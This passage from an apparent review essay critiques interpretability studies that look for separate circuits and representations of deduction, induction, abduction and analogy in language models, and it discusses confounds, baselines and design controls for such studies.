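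Most of this design could not have shown that the eight categories were wrong. The classifier could only output one of the eight labels, and any ranking puts some heads at the top. The same procedure might well find important heads for labels that nobody considers cognitive, such as whether the answer is a number, a phrase from the prompt or "yes". In CogQA, these answer types partly overlap with the functions, because calculations tend to produce numbers and retrieval tends to repeat the prompt. The classifier could have failed to tell the labels apart, but its success shows only that the heads' outputs differ between them.

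Testing retrieval against recall had a better chance of showing that the categories were wrong, but Ma and colleagues report such a test for only one of the 28 possible pairs of functions, and in only two of the six models. A proper test would suppress each of the eight groups of heads in turn and measure all eight functions each time, then repeat the procedure with rival labels.

Some other results suggest the categories may be too fine. The heads for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making clustered closely together. Ma and colleagues also shifted the outputs of selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B in the direction associated with correct answers. Accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 82 to 84 per cent whether they shifted the heads for calculation or those for understanding meaning.

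### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have compared circuits for deduction, induction, abduction and analogy on matched tasks. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity (2026)* covers all four in one controlled set of tasks, but it examines how training affects performance, not which circuits the model uses. It found the strongest positive relationships in performance between deduction and abduction and between induction and analogy. If performance reflects shared mechanisms, the circuits for deduction should overlap most with those for abduction, and the circuits for induction with those for analogy.

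For future work, Salimi and colleagues propose comparing the circuits for deduction, induction and abduction. They suggest using activation patching to locate the relevant components, followed by ablation and steering, but do not specify the tasks or the controls.

A convincing comparison would need at least two tasks for each kind of reasoning, each in two formats. With analogy as a fourth kind, that makes 16 circuits and 120 pairs, 24 of which pair circuits for the same kind of reasoning. Researchers could then check whether the kind of reasoning predicts similarity better than format or the number of steps does. They would also need a control task with no reasoning, such as looking up a name in a list, to measure how much any two circuits have in common. Finding each circuit twice, from separate sets of examples, would show how much similarity to expect when the task is the same.

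Abduction needs separate tasks for generating explanations and for choosing between them. In a medical benchmark run by Salimi and colleagues, the strongest model put the right disease in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when given a list to rank. The best result without a list was 63 per cent.

The model also has to be able to do the tasks, because otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Llama-3.1-8B solved 14 per cent of Cao and colleagues' symbolic deduction problems, 32 per cent of the induction problems and only 2 per cent of the abduction problems. The kinds of task should also be similarly difficult, but when Salimi and colleagues pooled published results, median accuracy was 80 per cent for deduction, 43 per cent for abduction and 29 per cent for induction. Sun and Saparov's problem generator could help, because it lets researchers adjust the difficulty of induction and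 abduction problems.

Researchers need to choose the altered prompts as carefully as the originals, because a component that behaves identically on both will not appear in the circuit. If the altered prompt changes a name in the premises but keeps the instruction, the circuit will tend to leave out components that respond to the instruction. Those components could be the ones that switch the model from deduction to abduction. Researchers could find them with a second set of prompt pairs in which the premises stay the same and the instruction changes.

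*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) offers one way to check whether two circuits follow the same steps. It describes components by their causal effects and the roles of the tokens they handle, and describes each circuit's structure independently of the model's size. Researchers can then compare what two circuits do as well as which connections they contain. Labels for individual heads would still have to allow for several functions, because Nguyen and colleagues found a head that helps choose both premises and rules.

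Researchers could test whether abduction reuses the mechanisms for deduction and induction by combining those two circuits and measuring how well the combination performs abduction. A fair comparison would be an equally large combination of the deduction circuit and a circuit for an unrelated task, such as verb agreement. If the first combination did much better, that would be good evidence of reuse. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the combined circuit might contain all the right parts but lack the connections between them.

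## Comparing internal representations with probes, steering vectors and similarity analysis

Circuit studies compare the components a model uses for different tasks. Researchers can also compare the internal vectors those components produce, which takes less work because they don't have to trace connections. Two papers from 2026 compared these vectors for deduction, induction and abduction and reached opposite conclusions. One reports a separate direction for each kind of reasoning, while the other attributes the apparent differences entirely to the format of the problems.

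### One vector for each kind of reasoning

*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang and Lei, 2026) uses a different dataset for each kind of reasoning. In JustLogic (deduction), the model is given a paragraph of premises and labels a statement true, false or uncertain. In DEER (induction), it is given several facts and writes a general rule that fits a template. In ART (abduction), it is given two observations and selects which of two hypotheses explains them better.

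For each dataset, Wang and Lei wrote a strong prompt and a weak one. The strong prompt for deduction lists argument forms such as modus ponens and includes an instruction to explain the reasoning briefly, while the weak prompt leaves out both. They kept the problems that the model got right with the strong prompt and wrong with the weak one. They recorded the internal vectors in a middle layer as the model wrote each answer, then averaged them to get one vector for the correct answer and one for the wrong one.

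Wang and Lei then trained one linear probe for each kind of reasoning to tell successes from failures. A linear probe multiplies each number in an internal vector by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a vector of the same length. They treat these weights as the model's "knowledge vector" for that kind of reasoning.

Wang and Lei compared the three vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They found that most of the cosines were close to 0 and concluded that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning in largely separate directions.

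They also steered with each vector at every token of the answer. The table shows scores before and after steering. Deduction and abduction scores are percentages of correct answers. Induction scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of the model's rule matches that of the correct rule.

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 → 55.2 | 26.4 → 27.1 | 32.3 → 39.2 |
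| Gemma-2-9B | 56.9 → 57.3 | 24.5 → 26.5 | 54.7 → 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.1 → 57.6 | 16.7 → 17.2 | 45.1 → 47.2 |

All nine scores rose, but seven rose by less than 3 points. The two large gains, both in Llama, came when the model always chose its most probable next token. When Wang and Lei averaged over five randomly sampled answers instead, Llama's gains shrank to 2.5 points for deduction and 0.1 for abduction.

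Llama's abduction score of 32 per cent before steering is also puzzling. Guessing between the two hypotheses would score 50 per cent, so poor reasoning alone can't explain the result. Wang and Lei excluded incomplete answers, but there may have been another problem with how the model gave its answers or how the software read them. Steering might have raised the score by reducing that problem.

### Why near-zero cosines are weak evidence

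Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B contain 4,096 numbers. For random directions, the cosine averages zero, and its typical size is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions:

1 / √4,096 = 1 / 64 ≈ 0.016

That is an angle within about one degree of 90. Vectors for three kinds of reasoning would have cosines near zero if the model represented the kinds separately, but also if the vectors were mostly noise.

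The induction vector could plausibly be noise. DEER's 438 training problems provide at most 876 averaged vectors. A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate that few examples perfectly, even with random labels. Many different sets of weights would separate them equally well, and training produces just one of them.

As with circuit overlap, the useful baseline is the similarity between two tasks of the same kind. If deduction vectors from JustLogic and another deduction dataset were also at right angles, the near-zero cosines would reflect differences between the datasets rather than between kinds of reasoning.

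*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) makes this sort of comparison for a different concept, whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text identical, which gave 36 directions for each of ten models. Two directions with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two with different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. The second figure is still far above chance, so the directions have something in common, but most of what each one captured depended on the wording. Wang and Lei used a single pair of prompts for each kind of reasoning, so their vectors could also differ because of wording.

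The steering results are better evidence because they show that the vectors affect the model's answers. But a vector specific to deduction should help with deduction more than with other tasks, and Wang and Lei do not report how the deduction vector affects induction or abduction. They did test all three vectors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Vector added to Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on GSM8K |
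|---|---|
| None | 76.3% |
| Deduction | 78.3% |
| Induction | 77.8% |
| Abduction | 78.2% |

The three vectors helped by about the same amount, so each may contain something generally useful, such as a tendency to write out the reasoning before answering. Among the deduction prompts, only the strong one asks the model to explain its reasoning. Directions at right angles can still have the same effect on the answer, because later layers respond to many directions at once. Wang and Lei report no comparison with random directions, so we don't know how much of the gain any small disturbance would produce.

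Another of their results suggests that the vectors' usefulness did not come from their separation. Wang and Lei retrained the vectors with an objective that rewarded larger cosines between them, while keeping each one close to sparse autoencoder features associated with its own kind of reasoning. The new vectors steered better than the originals in all nine cases. Wang and Lei take this as a sign that the kinds of reasoning complement each other, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the original vectors were noisy estimates of something they partly shared.

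The model's internal activity overlapped much more than we would expect from the cosines. Wang and Lei compared the most active sparse autoencoder features on the three datasets, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Without steering, the overlap was 0.60 between deduction and induction, 0.47 between deduction and abduction, and 0.44 between induction and abduction. One attention head in Llama's last layer was also fairly active for all three kinds of reasoning.

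They also found that the deduction vector made words such as "therefore" and "since" more likely, while the abduction vector made phrases such as "more plausible" more likely. This could reflect different ways of reasoning or merely different ways of writing about it, especially as the ART prompts ask which hypothesis is more plausible.

### A probe that fell from 100 per cent to chance

Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 750 problems, 250 for each kind of reasoning. They used logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 to represent deduction, school science questions from ARC-Challenge to represent induction, and αNLI, which uses the same ART problems as Wang and Lei, to represent abduction. They turned off the model's option to reason at length before answering. They then recorded its internal vectors at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe to predict the kind of reasoning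 from these vectors.

At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100 per cent accurate. The vectors for the three kinds formed clusters with almost no overlap. Papers that claim a model has distinct representations often report results like these.

A second probe predicted which benchmark each problem came from, also with 100 per cent accuracy. That was inevitable, because each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark. The probe for the kind of reasoning was still almost perfect when Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI, which has two answer options per question, and kept the two benchmarks with four. So the number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, though other differences between the benchmarks could.

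In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each internal vector from the problem's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's answer. They subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about 33.5 per cent accurate, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format accounted for all of the separation.

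Two further tests seemed to support the same result. In the first, the researchers compared the model's written answers with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. Only 42.5 per cent of answers best matched the expected description. In the second, they steered the model with the difference between the average vectors for two kinds of reasoning. This corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers that had been wrong, while random directions of the same size corrected 31.7 per cent (p = 0.286). They concluded that the model uses a largely uniform strategy for all three kinds.

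### Why the regression had to produce chance accuracy

The regression test was almost certain to give this result, because every LogiQA problem is labeled "deduction" and no other problem is. Predicting a vector from its benchmark and subtracting the prediction is therefore roughly the same as subtracting the average vector for that kind of reasoning.

Suppose that one number inside the model is always 10 during deduction and 0 during induction and abduction, and that later layers use it to choose the right procedure. This number would clearly represent deduction. Its average is 10 on LogiQA and 0 on each of the other two benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's average therefore makes the number 0 for every problem, and a probe can no longer find any difference.

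Neuroscientists have met this difficulty too. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) uses the example of predicting a person's gender from a brain scan. Men's brains are about 15 per cent larger on average, so a classifier could succeed by measuring size and ignoring finer differences in structure. Snoek and colleagues divide the information that helps predict gender into "true signal", which is related to gender but not to size, and "confounded signal", which is related to both. Regression removes the confounded signal and leaves the true signal.

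Regression can control for brain size when comparing men and women because some women have larger brains than some men. Sahoo and colleagues had no deductive problems from ARC-Challenge and no abductive problems from LogiQA, so the kind of reasoning was completely confounded with the format. The regression therefore removed all the information about the kind of reasoning, whether it came from the format or from the reasoning itself.

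Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed real signal, and suggest that future studies remove only the number of options and the length of the answer. But even length is not purely a matter of format, because one kind of reasoning may require longer answers than another.

Several of their other figures also need a second look. They report that a probe that knew only the number of options was 33.3 per cent accurate, but it should have reached about 67 per cent. The 250 problems with two options are all abduction, so the probe could classify all of them correctly. Always choosing deduction for the 500 problems with four options would give another 250 correct answers, for a total of 500 out of 750. There was probably a mistake in this check.

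The answers matched the descriptions 42.5 per cent of the time, which is low but well above chance. Guessing would produce about 250 matches in 750 answers, and the model produced about 319, a difference of more than five standard errors. This doesn't show that the model reasoned differently, because an answer can resemble a description through shared vocabulary alone. The mismatches are also hard to interpret. Many school science questions require a remembered fact and no induction, so a good answer to one of them may not resemble the description of induction.

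The steering test was too small to show much. It used at most 15 problems, so a 40 per cent success rate means at most six corrected answers. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives the reported p-value of (5 + 1) / (20 + 1), or about 0.29. Reliably detecting a difference of 8 percentage points would take several hundred problems. The steering vectors also had the same confound as the probe, since each was computed from the difference between two benchmarks.

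The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Wang and Lei found directions that can improve a model's answers, but didn't establish whether any of them is specific to one kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues showed that even a probe with perfect accuracy can't establish this when each kind comes from its own benchmark. They did not find out whether Qwen3-14B represents the kinds of reasoning when the format stays the same. Both papers are limited partly by the available benchmarks, most of which, as Salimi and colleagues note, isolate a single kind of reasoning.

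### Separating format from content

Researchers can avoid this by varying the format and content of the problems independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did so for the concept Noël studied, the difference between a test and an ordinary request.

| | Test | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
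| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | User requests as written |

Earlier studies had usually trained probes on only two of these groups, benchmark questions and unaltered user requests. Devbunova did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, then tried the probe on the other two groups. It classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten user requests as tests, but none of the casual test items. The probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark question. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on its output.

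Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. It misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all the casual test items. A regression would have discarded any information that format and content shared, whereas this design allowed the probe to learn a difference that didn't depend on layout.

The new probe may have relied on a different confound. Both groups of ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and neither group of test items did, so the probe could have learned to detect the topics people tend to raise with chatbots. Trying it on requests and test items from new sources would help show whether it did.

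A researcher could apply the same design to deduction and abduction by training a probe to distinguish them in problems written in sentences, then testing it on problems written in symbols. If the probe still distinguished them, the layout of the sentences could not explain the result.

An unbalanced set of problems is harder to repair afterwards. Snoek and colleagues tried discarding brain scans until brain size no longer predicted gender. This made the classifier look too accurate, because the discarded scans tended to be the hardest to classify. Regressing out brain size across the whole dataset made it look too inaccurate, sometimes significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they ran the regression separately in each round of training and testing. That correction would not have helped Sahoo and colleagues, because none of their signal was free of the confound.

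### How representational similarity analysis works

A probe searches for a direction that separates two labels. Representational similarity analysis instead measures which problems a system represents similarly. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method to neuroscientists who wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models. They could not match individual brain cells to units in a model, but they could check whether the brain and the model grouped the same images together.

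Similarity analysis can also test a theory about a single system by comparing the pattern of distances the theory predicts with the pattern in the data (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). The steps for one attention head in a language model are as follows.

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the head's output for each.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of outputs, usually as a cosine.
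3. Write down what the theory predicts for every pair, such as 1 if both prompts require the same kind of reasoning and 0 if they don't.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the measured similarities and the predictions.

The table gives invented results for two heads and four prompts: a deduction and an analogy, each written once in words and once in symbols.

| Pair of prompts | Same kind | Same format | Head X | Head Y |
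|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction in words and in symbols | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Analogy in words and in symbols | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Deduction and analogy, both in words | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Deduction and analogy, both in symbols | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Deduction in words, analogy in symbols | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deduction in symbols, analogy in words | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Head X has a correlation of 0.83 with the column for kind and 0 with the column for format, so it groups the prompts by kind of reasoning. Head Y has the reverse correlations, so it groups them by format. The highest possible correlation here is 0.83 because so many predictions are tied.

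Similarity analysis lets researchers test format and kind of reasoning in the same way, by how well each predicts the same set of similarities. They can also test a third factor, such as the number of steps in each problem, without collecting more data. But if every deduction is in words and every analogy is in symbols, kind and format make identical predictions, and the method can't separate them any better than a probe can.

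### Function vectors and concept vectors

No published study seems to have used this method on all four kinds of reasoning. In the closest one, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations such as those in four-term analogies. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and causes and effects, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama-3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

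They selected attention heads in two ways. First, they used activation patching, much as Yin and Steinhardt did, to find the heads that had the most effect when patched. The sum of these heads' outputs for a prompt is its function vector. Second, they used similarity analysis to find the heads whose outputs grouped the prompts by relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector.

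The function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, the function vector from word pairs was nearly orthogonal to the one from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they retained some information about format but grouped the prompts mainly by relation.

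Mostly different heads produced the two kinds of vector. The top 20 heads for each kind had between zero and four in common, depending on the model. The separation was less complete further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 100 heads for each kind had 28 in common, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Opiełka and colleagues then used both kinds of vector for steering. Their prompts mixed examples of two relations, such as English antonyms and translations into French, and ended with a new word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which received only 2 per cent. The researchers added a vector for "antonym" and recorded which tokens' probabilities rose by the most percentage points.

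| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts favoured the first letters of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start an answer such as "(a)". The concept vectors favoured "sweet" every time. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

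Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), function vectors made Llama-3.1-70B perform the task 58 per cent of the time on such prompts, compared with 2 per cent for concept vectors. It seems that a concept vector can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce a new one.

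In the 2026 paper, the researchers also patched between prompts of different formats, testing all six ordered pairs of formats in Llama-3.1-70B. The top five heads always included at least one of the original function vector heads and never a concept vector head. This suggests that patching did not miss the concept vector heads merely because the earlier tests copied values only between prompts of the same format. Two of the six tests are weak evidence, however, because patching from word pairs into multiple-choice prompts barely changed the answers.

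Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, which apply it. Or the concept heads might be a backup that the model rarely needs. The two groups of heads are in similar layers, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but nobody has tested either directly.

A search for a representation of deduction could run into the same split. Similarity analysis might find heads that group deductions together across formats, even though other heads produce the answers. A researcher who used activation patching might find the heads that produce the answers and conclude that deduction in words and deduction in symbols have nothing in common. Both findings could be correct for the heads examined. A convincing claim that deduction has its own representation would need to show that the same heads group deductions across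 formats and produce the answers.

The 2025 paper also found relations that seem to have no shared representation. For relations such as "antonym", the best head's outputs had a correlation of 0.75 with the predicted grouping, but for "previous" and "next", no head's correlation exceeded 0.16. Llama-3.1-70B was still 98 per cent accurate at naming the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, so it apparently handles "next" differently in different settings.

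This might explain why the model did badly on letter-string analogies when the alphabet was shuffled. It solved 35 per cent of these problems with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with a slightly shuffled one and none with a heavily shuffled one. A person who understood "next" as a general relation could look up the new order in the prompt. Cosine similarity only compares directions, so the model could still have a general concept of "next" in another form.

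### What similarity can miss

Two systems can contain the same information and still produce different similarities. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four artificial neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these four directions are 90 degrees apart.

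Suppose four neurons respond most strongly to signals from the north, east, south and west. A signal from the north activates only the first neuron, and a signal from the east activates only the second, so the similarity of the two responses is 0. If all four preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each signal activates two neurons equally. The two signals share one neuron, so the similarity rises to 0.5. A later layer can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Similarly, if the representations of deduction and analogy were more alike in one language model than in another, the two models might still reason in the same way.

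Similarity analysis can also give too much weight to features that are easy to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained many small networks to report two features of their input, one of which was often harder to compute than the other. If similarity reflected what the networks computed, those that reported the same two features should have looked most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. But biases in how strongly the networks represented each feature considerably distorted this pattern. In a language model, the format of a problem is probably much easier to compute than the kind of reasoning it requires, so format could dominate the similarities even if the model used both.

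### Controls for a comparison of kinds of reasoning

Matched tasks would remove the most obvious confounds, and a second task for each kind would supply the missing baseline for cosines. Researchers should also word each prompt in many ways. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between a probe's score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82, so a study with a single prompt could have reported either trend. Noël also estimated how reliably the scores ranked the models, on a scale of 0 to 1. With a single wording, the estimate was 0.02 and would stay there even with unlimited problems, but it would rise to 0.54 with unlimited wordings.

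Researchers should test a probe on data in a new format and from a new source before interpreting its accuracy. They should also compare it with probes trained on random labels and run the same analysis on a network with random weights. The regression that Sahoo and colleagues used would require each benchmark to contain more than one kind of reasoning. Otherwise, regressing out the confound also removes the information about which kind of reasoning is involved.

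A steering experiment would need to test more combinations of vector and problem type than either Wang and Lei or Sahoo and colleagues did. Researchers would test each of the three vectors on all three kinds of problem, with several hundred problems for each of the nine combinations. As controls, they would include random vectors of the same length and a vector for something irrelevant, such as answer length. A deduction vector would be selective if it raised deduction scores by 6 points and scores on the other two kinds by 1. If it raised all three by 4, it would be a general aid, like the vectors that improved GSM8K scores.

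Adding a steering vector shows only that it can change the model's behavior. To find out whether the model normally relies on the vector's direction, researchers can remove that direction from the model's internal vectors and repeat the tests.

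## Starting from the model's own divisions

Most of the experiments so far began with labels that people had chosen and then looked for matching differences inside a model. Researchers can also start with the model's internal vectors. They record these while the model writes out its reasoning, use software to group similar ones, and only then look for what each group has in common. If the four kinds of reasoning were the model's main divisions, they should appear among the groups even though the software wasn't given those labels.

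### From sentences to named categories

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) does this for nine thinking models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A thinking model is a base model trained further to reason at length in writing before it answers. The method has five steps.

1. The models answer 12,102 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects. This produces 430,122 sentences of written reasoning.
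2. For each sentence, the researchers average the internal vectors of its tokens in one layer.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these averages. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, it is tiny, with 5 to 50 features, of which at most three can be active for any sentence. Each feature serves as a category.
4. A language model, o4-mini, reads 200 sentences from each category, half of them the strongest examples and half picked at random, and writes a title and description.
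5. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the result. It tests whether the descriptions are good enough to sort sentences by, how well each sentence fits its category, and whether the categories differ from one another.

The researchers repeated this for six layers and ten sizes of autoencoder. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. The final taxonomies have between 5 and 15.

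These small autoencoders seem to change less than large ones when researchers retrain them. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one with 15 features five times, and on average 93.3 per cent of the features in one run matched a feature in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they also report that features within a single autoencoder often had cosines near 1, which is why they asked a language model to judge whether categories were distinct. If this was also true of the retrained autoencoders, even unrelated features would have passed the 0.7 threshold. Comparing mismatched pairs of features would show whether they did.

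### How the categories compare with the four kinds

The smallest taxonomy, for a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, has five categories: numeric computation, conditional reasoning, problem restatement, metacognitive markers (such as "Hmm" and "Let me think") and recall of domain knowledge. The taxonomies for the other models have more categories, but most fall into similar groups.

| Part of the solution | Examples of categories |
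|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | Listing given data, problem decomposition |
| Bringing in knowledge | Recalling standard equations, recalling legal doctrines |
| Calculating | Arithmetic computation, algebraic transformation |
| Considering possibilities | Proposing possible explanations, evaluating options |
| Monitoring | Acknowledging uncertainty, validating reasoning steps |
| Finishing | Drawing conclusions, answer declaration |

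Deduction is spread across several categories, including substituting numbers into a formula, working out a truth value and applying a legal rule to the facts of a case. Peirce would have called all three deduction because each applies a rule to a case. Abduction has closer counterparts. Three of the distilled models have a category for proposing explanations, although it also includes sentences about what an event might lead to. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model has separate categories for generating candidate answers and evaluating them, a division that resembles the disputed boundary between forming hypotheses and choosing among them.

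The eight models that had only one type of reasoning training have 95 categories between them. None of these categories covers induction (generalising from cases to a rule) or analogy (mapping a familiar situation onto a new one).

This is weak evidence that the models lack such divisions, because exam questions may seldom require either. The categories clearly depend on the questions, since seven of the nine taxonomies include a category specific to law, which is a subject rather than a way of reasoning. They also depend on using sentences as the unit. A model might list three cases in three sentences, suggest a rule in the fourth and check it in the fifth. A method that sorts single sentences would find listing, proposing and checking, but could not find the induction that these steps form together.

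### Whether the categories affect what a model writes

To test whether the categories influence a model's answers, Venhoff and colleagues used them to steer base models. For each category they trained a steering vector in the base model, along with a small network that sets how strongly to apply it. They then ran the base model and the thinking model side by side. When both predicted the same next token, the combined system used it. Otherwise, the autoencoder identified the most active category in the thinking model, and the base model generated a token with that category's vector added.

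The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent and the thinking model 97.2, and the hybrid recovered about 94 per cent of the gap between them by scoring 95.5. Four of the thinking models had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and their hybrids recovered an average of 76 per cent across three sets of mathematics problems. Four others had learned by distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written solutions, and their hybrids recovered only about 8 per cent. The published figure of 11 per cent seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both types of training.

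Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could also result from a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

Their control experiments matter more for the question of categories. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gap with the right category at each point but only 20 to 28 per cent with a random one. Random directions made performance worse than the base model's. Choosing the right category therefore helps, but the researchers fitted each vector to the tokens in its own category, so swapping vectors would probably also hurt performance if the categories were based on subject or layout. A stronger control would train new vectors for a rival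 grouping of the same size, or a single vector for every disagreement.

The titles came from whole sentences, while the steering used single tokens, so the titles may also describe the features poorly for single tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, 82 per cent of the steered tokens for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model fell under "problem restatement", but the base model is unlikely to have needed help mostly with restating the problem.

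Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, applied a similar method, called RISE, to one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used 500 mathematics problems and recorded the internal vector at the marker that separates one step from the next. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining an earlier step), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into a single direction *w* of length 1, and removed it from the model's internal vector *h* at each step:

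h′ = h − w(w·h)

The term in brackets measures how far *h* points along *w*. Removing that component made the model reflect less, and strengthening it made the model reflect more. In one example, the answer stayed correct either way, but the solution became shorter or longer. The direction evidently influences reflection, but it is less clear that reflection and backtracking are separate. Their features were much closer to each other than to the rest, and the researchers discarded features strongly active for both before steering.

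### Smaller operations that recur across tasks

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller units, which they call algorithmic primitives. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They recorded the internal vector at every token of solutions written by Microsoft's Phi-4 and its reasoning-trained version, then sorted the vectors into 50 clusters. One cluster was active during steps that selected the nearest city, a common shortcut. Others tended to appear just before a new route or a distance calculation.

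For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads to get a vector, then added it to Phi-4's internal vectors as the model solved new problems. The table shows how much four behaviours changed from their normal level.

| Vector added | Share of nearest-city routes | Number of routes | Position of first distance calculation | Words about checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | +56.1% | +72.0% | −73.6% | +104.3% |
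| New route | +4.8% | +143.9% | −76.0% | +25.0% |
| Compute distance | +22.2% | +36.5% | −86.5% | +198.9% |
| Compare and verify | +29.5% | +48.4% | −64.9% | +706.5% |

A negative number in the fourth column means that the calculation came earlier. The largest effect in each column comes from the vector with the matching role, but the vectors have considerable side effects. The one for computing distances, for example, also tripled the number of words about checking. Each figure is a best case, because it is the largest effect across several layers and strengths.

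A second experiment produced a cleaner result. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for "name the first node" and "name the last node" of a path from a simple task with solved examples, and added them to Phi-4 while it was in the middle of a travelling salesperson problem. The first vector made the model mention the first city of a route more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the second did not (p = 0.74). The second vector made it mention the last city more often (p < 10⁻⁶), while the first did not (p = 0.88). This is a double dissociation that holds across a large change of task, although it comes from boosting behaviours rather than damaging them. However, the researchers chose these two operations themselves and designed a task for each, rather than taking them from the clustering.

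Some of the vectors could also be combined. Llama-3-8B could pick the end point with the highest reward when it saw solved examples, but not without them. Adding the sum of two vectors, one for finding end points and one for comparing rewards, raised its performance without examples almost to its level with them. This worked in some models and failed in others, so models may combine operations in different ways.

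### How much people still decide

Venhoff and colleagues argue that naming the categories does not bring human assumptions back in, because the autoencoder has already formed those categories. Indeed, o4-mini could not move a sentence from one category to another, but people made many other decisions, which differed across the three studies.

| Decision | Venhoff and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lippl and colleagues |
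|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Average over a sentence | Marker between steps | Single token |
| Source of the text | Exam questions | Mathematics | Route-finding, logic and mathematics |
| Number of groups | 5 to 15 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Naming | o4-mini writes titles | GPT-5 applies three set labels | People and GPT-4o |

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one team settled on 15 categories and another used 2,048 features. Both numbers depended partly on the researchers' choices. Lippl and colleagues call the layer, the number of clusters and the behaviours they counted "choice points", and report that their findings held when they varied the layer and the number of clusters.

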